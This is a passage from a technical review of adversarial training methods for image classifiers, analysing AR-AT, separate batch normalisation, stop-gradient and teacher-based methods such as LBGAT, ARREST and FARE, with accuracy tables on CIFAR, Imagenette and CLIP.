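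The benefit doesn't carry over fully to penalties on a network's outputs. Waseda and colleagues also tested a version of TRADES with stop-gradient and an added classification loss on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, it reached 85.62% clean accuracy and 48.58% accuracy under AutoAttack with separate batch normalisation layers, compared with 80.90% and 49.93% with shared layers. Separate layers therefore raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.4, which is a good trade-off.

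Waseda and colleagues explain the gains with the mixture hypothesis and offer two measurements as support. The first is the growing distance between clean and adversarial representations, which they take as a sign that shared layers may estimate the adversarial statistics poorly. But this distance is weak evidence that the statistics of the two groups differ. Suppose a channel's values for two clean images are 1 and 3, and an attack changes them to 3 and 1. Each value has moved by 2, yet both groups have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so shared layers would estimate these statistics exactly.

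In the second, more direct measurement, the running means varied a lot throughout training when the layers were shared. With separate layers, the clean means varied less, and the adversarial means varied about as much as the shared ones or less. Waseda and colleagues conclude that separating the layers makes the estimates more stable.

This could happen if the program sends clean and adversarial images through the network as separate batches. In the example with means of 2 and 6, a running mean that moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch would eventually alternate between about 3.9 and 4.1. The layer would also behave differently in training and testing. It would subtract 2 from the clean activation 3 in training but about 4 in testing, so the result would change from 1 to about −1. Separate layers would remove both problems. However, these problems would matter much only if the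 clean and adversarial means were far apart, and Zhang and colleagues found them almost equal when the affine parameters were the same. The test networks also use the adversarial layers, where the improvement in stability was smaller.

A third experiment shows how much accuracy depends on which batch normalisation layers are used. Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with their full method and tested it with each set of layers, leaving all other weights unchanged. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

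| Layers used in testing | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main (trained on adversarial images) | 87.93 | 52.13 |
| Auxiliary (trained on clean images) | 92.84 | 1.98 |

The auxiliary layers recover about five points of clean accuracy, bringing the network close to an ordinary ResNet-18, but nearly all the robustness disappears. The shared filters evidently still carry information that helps with clean images, and the main layers suppress some of it. An attacker can probably exploit that information, like the weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues.

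Waseda and colleagues always separated the statistics and the affine parameters together, so these experiments don't show which of the two matters. The results fit the two-task explanation just as well as the mixture hypothesis. With its own scales and offsets, the clean branch can use fragile patterns to lower its classification loss without making the adversarial branch use them in the same way. Training the same networks with shared statistics and separate affine parameters would test this directly. If the gains remained, mixed statistics would not be the cause.

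### Networks with layer normalisation

The cause matters for transformers, which use layer normalisation and now compete with convolutional networks on images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Layer normalisation standardises each token separately, so it doesn't mix statistics from clean and adversarial inputs. If mixed statistics were the problem, transformers wouldn't have it, and giving them separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial inputs would achieve nothing. If the two tasks need different parameters, transformers should fail in the same way as convolutional networks and benefit from the same remedy.

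Waseda and colleagues say that their method may not apply directly to transformers and leave open whether separate layers would work there. Rebuffi and colleagues had already tested separate parameters in a transformer, but without an invariance penalty. They trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet and attacked it with 40-step PGD at 4/255. The table gives accuracies in percent. Where the network has separate parameters for clean and adversarial inputs, the figures are for the adversarial parameters.

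| Training | Separate parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 82.64 | 0 |
| Adversarial images only | None | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Mixed | None | 82.37 | 0 |
| Mixed | Scales and offsets | 77.65 | 50.02 |
| Mixed | Classification token | 77.69 | 49.87 |

Mixed training with shared normalisation layers again produced no robustness, even though layer normalisation never combines statistics from different images. Using separate scales and offsets for clean and adversarial inputs raised robust accuracy to 50.02%. Separating the classification token, a learned token that passes through the network with the image, worked almost as well. This adds only 768 parameters and leaves the normalisation layers shared.

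Compared with training only on adversarial images, mixed training with separate parameters raised clean accuracy by less than one point and lowered robust accuracy by about six points. Putting slightly more weight on the adversarial loss reduced the drop in robust accuracy to four points. As in Xie and Yuille's experiments, separate parameters kept mixed training from failing but didn't make it clearly better than adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues also blended the clean and adversarial tokens after training, which moved the network smoothly between high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy.

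Separate parameters may help less in a transformer with an invariance penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network, the penalty alone prevented the failure that separate parameters prevent here.

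## Asymmetric representation regularisation and its results

Waseda and colleagues' asymmetric representation-regularised adversarial training (AR-AT), published at ICLR 2025, combines stop-gradient with separate batch normalisation layers. Used alone, stop-gradient had given mixed results and the separate layers modest ones. Combining them raises clean accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, but it is less clear that invariance is the reason.

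### One training step

AR-AT trains one set of convolutional filters with two sets of batch normalisation layers. The main layers process adversarial images and the auxiliary layers process clean ones. One weight update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 clean images x and run ten PGD steps against the ordinary classification loss to get their adversarial copies x′.
2. Pass x′ through the network with the main layers, which gives class probabilities p(x′) and a representation z′.
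3. Pass x through the same filters with the auxiliary layers, which gives class probabilities p_aux(x) and a representation z_aux.
4. Feed z′ into a small extra network h, called the predictor, whose task is to output z_aux.
5. Measure the cosine distance between h(z′) and z_aux, treating z_aux as a constant.
6. Add this distance to the classification losses for both versions, and update the filters, the normalisation layers and the predictor.

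The full method compares representations at K layers, each with its own predictor, so the loss is

$$L_{\text{AR-AT}} = \alpha\,\text{CE}(p(x'), y) + \beta\,\text{CE}(p_{\text{aux}}(x), y) + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Dist}\big(h_k(z'_k),\,\text{sg}(z_{\text{aux},k})\big)$$

Stop-gradient removes only the penalty's direct effect on the clean representation, which still changes during training. Both branches share their filters, so an update that moves z′ also moves z_aux, and the clean classification loss keeps training the auxiliary branch.

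The predictor consists of two linear layers. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, each representation has 512 activations after averaging over the image, and the predictor reduces them to 128 before expanding them back to 512. The predictor makes the penalty more lenient. If the clean representation is (3, 4) and the adversarial one is (4, 3), their cosine distance is 0.04, but a predictor that swaps the two entries reduces it to zero. The adversarial representation therefore only has to contain the information needed to predict the clean one. Since all images share the same predictor, it can correct only changes that follow a common pattern.

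At test time, the network discards the predictors and auxiliary layers and sends every image through the main layers, so it is as small and fast as an ordinary network. As in classical adversarial training, it standardises clean images with statistics computed only from adversarial ones.

### Setting the weights and choosing the layers

A simple rule sets the two classification weights for each epoch t, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

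$$\alpha_t = A_{t-1}, \qquad \beta_t = 1 - A_{t-1}$$

Here A is the share of clean training images that the network with the auxiliary layers classified correctly in the previous epoch. At 60% accuracy, the adversarial loss has a weight of 0.6 and the clean loss 0.4. At 95%, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, so training concentrates on adversarial images once the network classifies most clean ones correctly.

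Waseda and colleagues compared the rule with fixed weights on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, in percent.

| Adversarial weight, clean weight | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | 90.81 / 52.72 | 87.93 / 52.13 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 91.39 / 49.17 | 88.91 / 51.75 |
| 1.0, 0.5 | 91.48 / 49.01 | 88.55 / 52.12 |
| 1.0, 0.1 | 90.80 / 49.46 | 87.55 / 52.27 |
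| 0.5, 1.0 | 91.71 / 50.35 | 89.01 / 51.37 |
| 0.1, 1.0 | 91.85 / 48.51 | 89.08 / 46.73 |

For ResNet-18, fixed weights of 1.0 and 0.5 give 0.6 points more clean accuracy than the rule and the same PGD accuracy. For the larger network, the rule gives at least 2.4 points more PGD accuracy than any fixed pair. This is odd, because late in training the rule should produce weights close to 1.0 and 0.1, and that fixed pair reached only 49.46%. The gain must come from the early epochs, when the rule puts more weight on clean images, or from chance.

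AR-AT sets the penalty weight γ to 30 for ResNet-18 and 100 for WideResNet-34-10. A stronger penalty in TRADES raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, whereas in AR-AT the two mostly rise or fall together. Raising γ from 30 to 120 lowers ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.93% to 86.46% and its PGD accuracy from 52.13% to 50.15%. For WideResNet-34-10, raising γ from 10 to 100 increases clean accuracy from 89.21% to 91.29% and PGD accuracy from 48.71% to 52.24%.

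Waseda and colleagues recommend comparing representations after every ReLU in the network's last stage, of which ResNet-18 has four. This raises clean accuracy from 86.28% to 87.93% for ResNet-18 and from 88.87% to 90.81% for the larger network, compared with using only the final representation. PGD accuracy also rises slightly in both. Adding the second-to-last stage of the larger network lowers its PGD accuracy to 50.74%. They say the choice of layers isn't critical as long as they come late in the network, but it can still change clean accuracy by almost two points.

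They split CIFAR only into training and validation images, with no third set for tuning, so the winning settings may look slightly better than they are.

### What each part adds

The next table starts from the symmetric loss with shared layers and shows the effect of each remedy. These versions compare only the final representation and have no predictor or automatic weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy. The first three columns of figures show changes in percentage points, and the last shows the resulting accuracies in percent.

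| Dataset and network | Stop-gradient only | Separate layers only | Both | Result with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.5 / −1.3 | +1.4 / +1.5 | +2.6 / +2.8 | 85.51 / 49.30 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | +0.4 / +0.9 | +0.9 / +6.1 | +2.0 / +6.8 | 88.27 / 47.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +1.3 / +0.5 | +2.2 / +2.8 | +6.8 / +2.6 | 67.04 / 22.25 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | +0.1 / −1.0 | +1.0 / +3.6 | +6.2 / +3.7 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

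In every row, the two remedies together raise clean accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra gain is largest on CIFAR-100. With separate layers in place, adding stop-gradient raises ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 62.41% to 67.04%, while AutoAttack accuracy stays at about 22%. The larger network gains 5.2 points of clean accuracy, also with almost no change in robustness. Most of the robustness gain comes from the separate layers, except for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

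A penalty on the network's outputs behaves similarly. In the modified version of TRADES with separate layers, stop-gradient raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.13% to 85.62% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.97% to 48.58%.

According to Waseda and colleagues, each remedy depends on the other because stop-gradient lets the clean and adversarial representations drift apart, and shared layers handle this divergence badly. But the quality of the target could also explain the result. In the full method, the auxiliary branch classifies 92.84% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its representation is a good target. Without stop-gradient, the penalty would also pull this branch towards the less accurate adversarial representation. With shared layers, there is no separate clean branch to imitate. This explanation doesn't depend on mixed normalisation statistics. Measuring the auxiliary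 branch's accuracy with and without stop-gradient could test it.

The predictor has a smaller effect. The table gives clean accuracy and 20-step PGD accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Other remedies in place | Without predictor | With predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93 / 48.89 | 83.49 / 48.22 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 / 48.57 | 83.00 / 49.14 |
| Separate layers | 84.35 / 51.34 | 84.07 / 50.79 |
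| Both | 85.51 / 51.46 | 86.29 / 52.40 |

The predictor raises both accuracies when stop-gradient is used and lowers PGD accuracy when it isn't, in each case by less than one point. Another table in the same paper lists the clean accuracy of the version with all three parts as 87.23% instead of 86.29%, which would make the predictor's gain with both remedies 1.7 points instead of 0.8. In that table, AutoAttack accuracy is 49.30% with or without the predictor. On CIFAR-100, the predictor adds 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

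Waseda and colleagues borrowed the predictor from SimSiam, a method for learning representations without labels, and think that it stabilises training. The attack finds different perturbations as the weights change, so the adversarial representation keeps shifting. The predictor can adjust to some of these shifts by changing its own weights, so the classifier's filters change less. In their measurements, adversarial representations changed less between epochs with the predictor, and the loss gradient had a smaller norm.

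However, a predictor that fits well also makes the penalty smaller, and a smaller penalty usually has a smaller gradient. The measurements are therefore consistent with the predictor simply making the penalty more lenient. Training without a predictor but with a lower learning rate would help show whether steadier updates are enough to produce the gain.

The ablation also weakens the case for comparing representations instead of outputs. With stop-gradient and separate layers but no predictor, the representation penalty performs about as well as the modified TRADES: its clean accuracy is 0.1 points lower and its AutoAttack accuracy is 0.7 points higher. The full AR-AT is about two points more accurate on clean images than either, mainly because of the predictor and the additional layers. Representations may still have a practical advantage, since a network has many layers to compare but only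 one output.

### Accuracy compared with other methods

The main results use the complete method at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy. The two AR-AT columns are in percent. The last three columns show AR-AT's lead over each method in percentage points, without weight averaging. Imagenette contains larger photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, with only 9,469 training images.

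| Dataset and network | AR-AT | AR-AT with weight averaging | Lead over adversarial training | Lead over TRADES | Lead over MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.82 / 49.02 | 86.44 / 50.28 | +4.1 / +6.6 | +6.6 / +0.5 | +5.7 / +1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 90.06 / 54.03 | +4.8 / +4.5 | +6.6 / −1.0 | +4.8 / +1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 67.17 / 24.36 | +11.7 / +3.9 | +12.8 / −0.2 | +13.0 / −2.7 |
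| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 72.51 / 24.18 | 72.37 / 27.31 | +12.7 / +0.2 | +14.9 / −2.7 | +14.8 / −0.7 |
| Imagenette | 88.66 / 59.28 | – | +4.1 / +7.0 | +9.5 / +5.3 | +4.6 / −0.6 |

AR-AT has the highest clean accuracy in every row, by 4 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 to 15 points on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy is higher than that of TRADES or MART in some rows and lower in others. AR-AT therefore mainly improves clean accuracy, with roughly the same robustness as the older penalties.

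In slides on the method, Waseda and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.17% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-18. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores 10.4 points lower, and AR-AT scores 6.4 points lower. AR-AT therefore recovers about two fifths of the lost clean accuracy and also raises robust accuracy.

AR-AT's robustness gain over adversarial training is partly due to the weak baseline, but its lead in clean accuracy hardly depends on which baseline is used. Compared with the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues, AR-AT's clean accuracy is 11 points higher, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.6 points lower. Compared with the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34-10 of Ye and colleagues, its clean accuracy is five points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack is one point lower.

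Weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average of those from several points in training. It raises AR-AT's robust accuracy by 1 to 3.3 points and lowers its clean accuracy by at most 1.4. The TRADES and MART figures don't include it, so AR-AT with averaging should be compared with a baseline that also uses it. Wang and colleagues list plain adversarial training with weight averaging at 83.50% clean and 49.89% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, for a close variant of ResNet-18. AR-AT with averaging is 2.9 points higher in clean accuracy and only 0.4 points higher in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the averaged baseline reaches 57.26% and 25.83%, so AR-AT is ten points higher in clean accuracy but 1.5 points lower in robust accuracy.

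Waseda and colleagues also compare AR-AT with results from other papers. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, training with adversarial weight perturbation reached 85.57% clean and 54.04% AutoAttack accuracy. AR-AT with weight averaging has the same robust accuracy and 4.5 points more clean accuracy. A combination of TRADES, weight perturbation and random weight noise was more robust, reaching 57.10% under AutoAttack with 86.10% clean accuracy.

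Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain AR-AT's results. For ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy is only about three points lower than 20-step PGD accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' hybrid training with shared layers, the gap was more than 40 points.

AR-AT also works when the attacker's limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest entry. Waseda and colleagues set this limit to 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 2.3/255, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels. The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy in percent. The baseline network is a slightly different variant of ResNet-18.

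| Dataset | Adversarial training | AR-AT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.91 / 65.93 | 92.10 / 68.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.50 / 35.27 | 73.86 / 37.92 |

Both accuracies rise on both datasets, and CIFAR-100 again shows by far the larger gain in clean accuracy.

AR-AT adds little training time to adversarial training. On one graphics processor, a batch took 0.140 seconds with AR-AT, 15% longer than the 0.122 seconds with adversarial training. Most of the computation is in the ten attack steps, which are the same in both methods. AR-AT adds a pass for the clean images and updates for the predictors and auxiliary layers.

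TRADES took 51% longer than adversarial training. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to its attack, which compares the adversarial output with the clean one and so needs passes for both. However, the weights don't change during the attack, so a program could compute the clean output once and reuse it. Part of the difference may therefore come from the implementation.

### Whether the network became more invariant

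If AR-AT works by making the network more invariant, its clean and adversarial representations should be more similar than those of an adversarially trained network. Waseda and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the two representations at the layer just before the output, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives each average and the corresponding angle.

| Training | Cosine similarity | Angle | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
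|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 19.6° | 83.77 | 42.42 |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 19.1° | 87.82 | 49.02 |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 14.2° | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Symmetric loss | 0.9985 | 3.1° | 82.93 | 46.50 |

Waseda and colleagues conclude that AR-AT achieves both high invariance and high accuracy, but their figures support only the claim about accuracy. AR-AT reduces the angle by half a degree compared with adversarial training, and its cosine similarity is only a tenth of the way from that of adversarial training to that of TRADES. The symmetric loss produces an almost perfectly invariant network that is worse than AR-AT on both accuracies.

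The design of the penalty explains why invariance barely increased. At test time, clean and adversarial images both pass through the main layers, and the cosine similarity presumably compares those two representations. During training, AR-AT's penalty instead compares the predictor's output for the adversarial image with a clean representation from the auxiliary layers. The main layers never process a clean image during training, and the predictor allows the adversarial and clean representations to differ in any way it can correct.

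The penalty may therefore work mainly by passing information from the accurate clean branch to the robust one. A label specifies only the correct class. The clean representation also contains hundreds of activations that describe how the image resembles other images, and the adversarial branch may classify new images better by imitating them. This would fit the larger gains on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images, and the gains from comparing more layers.

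A network can also become more robust without its representations becoming more alike. Suppose a classifier assigns each image to the class whose typical representation is closest in direction to the image's own. If two classes are 30° apart, the boundary lies 15° from each, and an attack that turns a typical representation by 19° towards the other class changes the prediction. If the classes are 60° apart, the same attack fails. AR-AT's classes are more clearly separated in the two-dimensional plot, which fits this idea, but such plots distort distances, so measuring the angles between classes directly would give better evidence.

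Wang and Liu's view is that too much invariance worsens the trade-off. AR-AT's advantage over TRADES and the symmetric loss fits this view, since both produce more invariant networks than AR-AT does. But adversarial training produces networks that are about as invariant as AR-AT's and less accurate on both measures, so the degree of invariance can't explain AR-AT's lead over adversarial training.

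It is also hard to tell how much the penalty contributes. The smallest γ that Waseda and colleagues tested was 10, which gave ResNet-18 nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the default of 30. A test at γ = 0 would be more informative, because it leaves only hybrid adversarial training with separate layers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 82.77% clean and 46.19% AutoAttack accuracy. AR-AT is five points better on clean images and almost three under attack, so the penalty probably helps, but differences in training recipe could account for part of this gap.

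### Limits and later comparisons

Waseda and colleagues name two limits of AR-AT. There is no rule for choosing which layers to compare in a new kind of network, and the method may not apply directly to networks without batch normalisation, such as transformers. Separate scales and offsets may ease the second limit, since they kept mixed training from failing in Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer. AR-AT's penalty could be combined with them, though its effect in a transformer is unknown.

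All the results for AR-AT come from the researchers who proposed it, and two 2026 papers on the trade-off leave it out of their comparisons. Ye and colleagues compare their method with adversarial training, TRADES and weight perturbation. Wang and colleagues compare theirs with nine earlier methods in one table and 11 in another. They rank the methods by the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Their best entry on CIFAR-100, a version of Robust Alignment with weight averaging, scores 42.5 with a close variant of ResNet-18.

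AR-AT with weight averaging would score 45.8 by the same measure. Its clean accuracy is ten points higher than Robust Alignment's (67.17% against 56.92%), but its AutoAttack accuracy is almost four points lower (24.36% against 28.08%).

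## Why a separate teacher network helps

In AR-AT, the robust branch learns partly by imitating the clean branch of the same network. Two older methods, LBGAT and ARREST, use a second network for this and get results close to AR-AT's. Waseda and colleagues believe the second network helps because it avoids gradient conflict and mixed normalisation. A simpler explanation is that an accurate network is a good one to imitate.

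### Learning from another network's outputs

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. It was originally used to compress a large network into a small one. In adversarial training, the teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the adversarial copy. The teacher doesn't have to be robust, because only the student is used after training.

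A teacher's output contains more information than a label. Suppose that, for a picture of a dog, the teacher's logits for dog, cat and truck are 5, 4 and −3, and the student's logits for the attacked copy are 3, 4 and 2. Cross-entropy with the label "dog" pushes the cat logit down about seven times as hard as the truck logit, because the student gives "cat" the higher probability. Matching the teacher's logits instead leaves the cat logit unchanged and mainly lowers the truck logit. The student learns that a dog resembles a cat much more than a truck.

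### LBGAT: a teacher that trains with the student

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, trained both networks at the same time, from random weights. With f for the student's logits and g for the teacher's, the loss of their method, LBGAT, is

$$L_{\text{LBGAT}} = \text{MSE}\big(f(x'),\,g(x)\big) + \text{CE}\big(g(x),\,y\big)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Only the teacher learns from the labels. When the student also had a classification loss on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.55% to 55.50% and its clean accuracy barely changed.

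The student was a WideResNet-34-10 and the teacher a smaller ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent. The last row shows the results of adding the TRADES penalty between the student's own clean and adversarial outputs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.80 / 0 | 78.76 / 0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 / 52.64 | 56.50 / 26.87 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 / 52.86 | 70.03 / 27.05 |
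| LBGAT with TRADES penalty, β = 6 | 81.98 / 53.14 | 60.43 / 29.34 |

LBGAT is about as robust as TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Adding the invariance penalty inside the student removes most or all of this advantage and raises robustness by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100.

Cui and colleagues also tried a fixed teacher, trained beforehand on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 71.27% clean accuracy and 28.70% accuracy under PGD with this teacher, compared with 70.03% and 33.01% with a teacher trained alongside it. They suggest that a teacher trained with the student can adjust its decision boundary to be easier to make robust. However, the fixed teacher combined two large networks, while the jointly trained teacher was a ResNet-18, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training teacher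 and student together.

### ARREST: a frozen teacher

Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, start from an ordinary network that has already learnt to classify clean images. A frozen copy becomes the teacher. A second copy becomes the student and trains on adversarial images for 20 epochs with the loss

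$$L_{\text{ARREST}} = \text{CE}\big(p(x'),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\text{Dist}\big(z',\,z_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

where z′ is the student's representation of the adversarial image, z_teacher is the teacher's representation of the clean one, and λ is 50. The distance depends only on the angle between the two.

ARREST also uses noisy replay. During the first ten epochs, it compares the two networks' representations of each clean image. If the angle between them exceeds a threshold, usually 30°, the student trains on the image with random noise instead of an adversarial perturbation. Lowering the threshold raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness. When the student trained on the clean image without noise, clean accuracy stayed high but the student gained no robustness.

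The table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10, again as clean and AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.53 / 0 | 95.37 / 0 |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 84.71 / 44.19 | 87.14 / 44.04 |
| Adversarial, from the ordinary network | 84.08 / 45.36 | 87.54 / 48.74 |
| The same with representation matching | 85.11 / 46.01 | 88.52 / 50.20 |
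| The same with noisy replay only | 85.52 / 45.29 | 88.94 / 48.63 |
| ARREST (both) | 86.63 / 46.14 | 90.24 / 50.20 |

Starting from an accurate network does little by itself to improve clean accuracy. Matching the teacher's representations adds one point in both networks, and noisy replay adds another 1.5 to 1.7 points. The full method recovers about a fifth of the clean accuracy that the ResNet-18 loses in adversarial training, and nearly two fifths of what the larger network loses.

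On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet-34-10 reached 73.05% clean accuracy and 24.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.59% and 22.86% for adversarial training. ARREST has two to three points more clean accuracy than LBGAT and almost three points less robust accuracy on both datasets. AR-AT is within 0.7 points of ARREST on both measures for this network.

### Blocked gradients and separate normalisation

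Waseda and colleagues offer two reasons why a separate teacher works. It acts like a stop-gradient, because the penalty can't pull the student's clean representation towards its adversarial one. It also acts like split batch normalisation, because clean and adversarial images pass through different networks.

To test this, they built versions of their own method in which the clean and adversarial branches shared all layers up to a chosen depth and had separate ones after it. The versions ranged from two entirely separate networks to one fully shared network. Waseda and colleagues published the results as a graph, without exact figures:

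- The symmetric loss struggled to become robust with shared layers and did better with separate networks.
- So did the one-way penalty with shared batch normalisation.
- AR-AT, which has both remedies, kept its accuracy when the branches shared layers and even improved.

These results fit the claim, since a second network helps most when the other remedies are missing. But separate networks also let the clean branch use all its filters for clean images, which should make it a better teacher.

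The claim about gradients also doesn't quite describe LBGAT. Its matching loss updates both networks, so the teacher does move towards the student's adversarial output. But a second network lets the two pulls act on separate weights. In the earlier one-weight network, the pulls were 0.22 and −0.20 and almost cancelled. With a weight each, the student receives the full 0.22 and the teacher the full −0.20. The teacher may become less accurate, but the student's weights no longer have to serve both purposes.

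Cui and colleagues had run a similar sharing test on CIFAR-100. When teacher and student shared their convolutional filters but kept separate batch normalisation, clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.05% to 24.02%. Separate normalisation was therefore not enough to replace a separate network. The penalty in this test still pulled teacher and student towards each other, which could explain why AR-AT, with its one-way penalty, can share filters without the same drop in accuracy.

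### One-way TRADES

A more direct test is to see whether TRADES performs like LBGAT when modified with stop-gradient and split layers, as Waseda and colleagues did. The table gives their results, in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| One-way TRADES with split layers | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| The same without stop-gradient | 82.13 | 48.97 |
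| The same without split layers | 80.90 | 49.93 |
| LBGAT | 85.50 | 49.26 |

With both split layers and stop-gradient, TRADES gains 4.4 points of clean accuracy at the same robustness and nearly matches LBGAT. Split layers alone add only 0.9 points, and stop-gradient alone gives slightly lower accuracy than unmodified TRADES.

Waseda and colleagues interpret the match with LBGAT as support for their explanation. But the one-way version also differs from TRADES in adding a classification loss on adversarial images and swapping the two outputs in the Kullback-Leibler divergence. TRADES with these two changes but neither remedy would be a better baseline than unmodified TRADES.

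As with AR-AT, the need for both remedies could also mean that the robust branch benefits from imitating an accurate clean branch. We therefore can't tell from similar accuracy which mechanism is at work.

### Better targets

Classical adversarial training has no invariance penalty and trains only on adversarial images, so it has neither of the two problems, yet its clean accuracy is lower than that of LBGAT and ARREST. Removing the problems can therefore explain why a teacher does less harm than an ordinary invariance penalty, but not why adding a teacher improves on adversarial training. To produce that improvement, the student must learn something from the teacher that the labels don't provide.

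Cui and colleagues argue that an ordinary network has learnt how the classes relate to each other and that the student inherits that network's decision boundary. This would explain why the gain in clean accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has more classes to relate. The invariance measurements of Waseda and colleagues also fit this explanation. LBGAT's student was more accurate and more robust than a network trained with plain adversarial training, although it was less invariant, with a cosine similarity between clean and adversarial representations of 0.9236 compared with 0.9423.

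Suzuki and colleagues also attribute the benefit to the teacher's representations. On clean test images, ARREST's representations had a cosine similarity of 0.901 with the ordinary network's, compared with 0.255 for an adversarially trained network. But the second figure is weak evidence, because networks that start from different random weights can store the same information in different activations. Fine-tuning from the ordinary network raised the similarity to 0.753 without a clear gain in clean accuracy.

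One of their experiments suggests that the benefit to clean accuracy depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student matches. Matching the teacher's logits during fine-tuning gave the WideResNet-34-10 87.45% clean accuracy, compared with 87.54% without a teacher, though robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Matching representations gave 88.52% clean accuracy. Unlike LBGAT, the logit version kept the classification loss on adversarial images, which may have limited how much the teacher could help.

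An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying only the teacher's quality. The students would start from the same weights and train with the same loss, but each would have a different frozen teacher. One teacher would be a fully trained ordinary network, and another would be the same network stopped early, at about 85% clean accuracy. Both would block gradients and keep normalisation separate equally well, so the students should be about equally accurate if those properties explain the benefit. If the targets matter, the student with the better teacher should be more accurate. A third student could learn from altered outputs that keep the teacher's probability for the correct class but spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes, which would show how much the relations between classes contribute.

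### Fixed targets for vision-language models

Something close to this experiment has been done with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the particular classes. The image encoders in the experiments below are mostly vision transformers, which have no batch statistics to mix.

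Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, made the image encoder robust with a method called FARE. Its loss compares the new encoder φ with a frozen copy of the original, φ₀:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

FARE needs no labels because its only target is the original embedding. Its predecessor, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match adversarial images with the text of their correct ImageNet labels. Both methods fine-tune on ImageNet, and neither sends a gradient into a clean branch, so they differ mainly in the target.

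The table gives accuracies in percent for a large CLIP encoder before and after two epochs of fine-tuning. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the first two attacks of AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255. The last column averages the results over 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9 / 0 | 73.1 / 0 |
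| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 / 62.3 | 60.0 / 43.6 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 / 46.1 | 67.0 / 43.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 / 60.6 | 54.2 / 42.3 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 / 52.4 | 61.1 / 45.9 |

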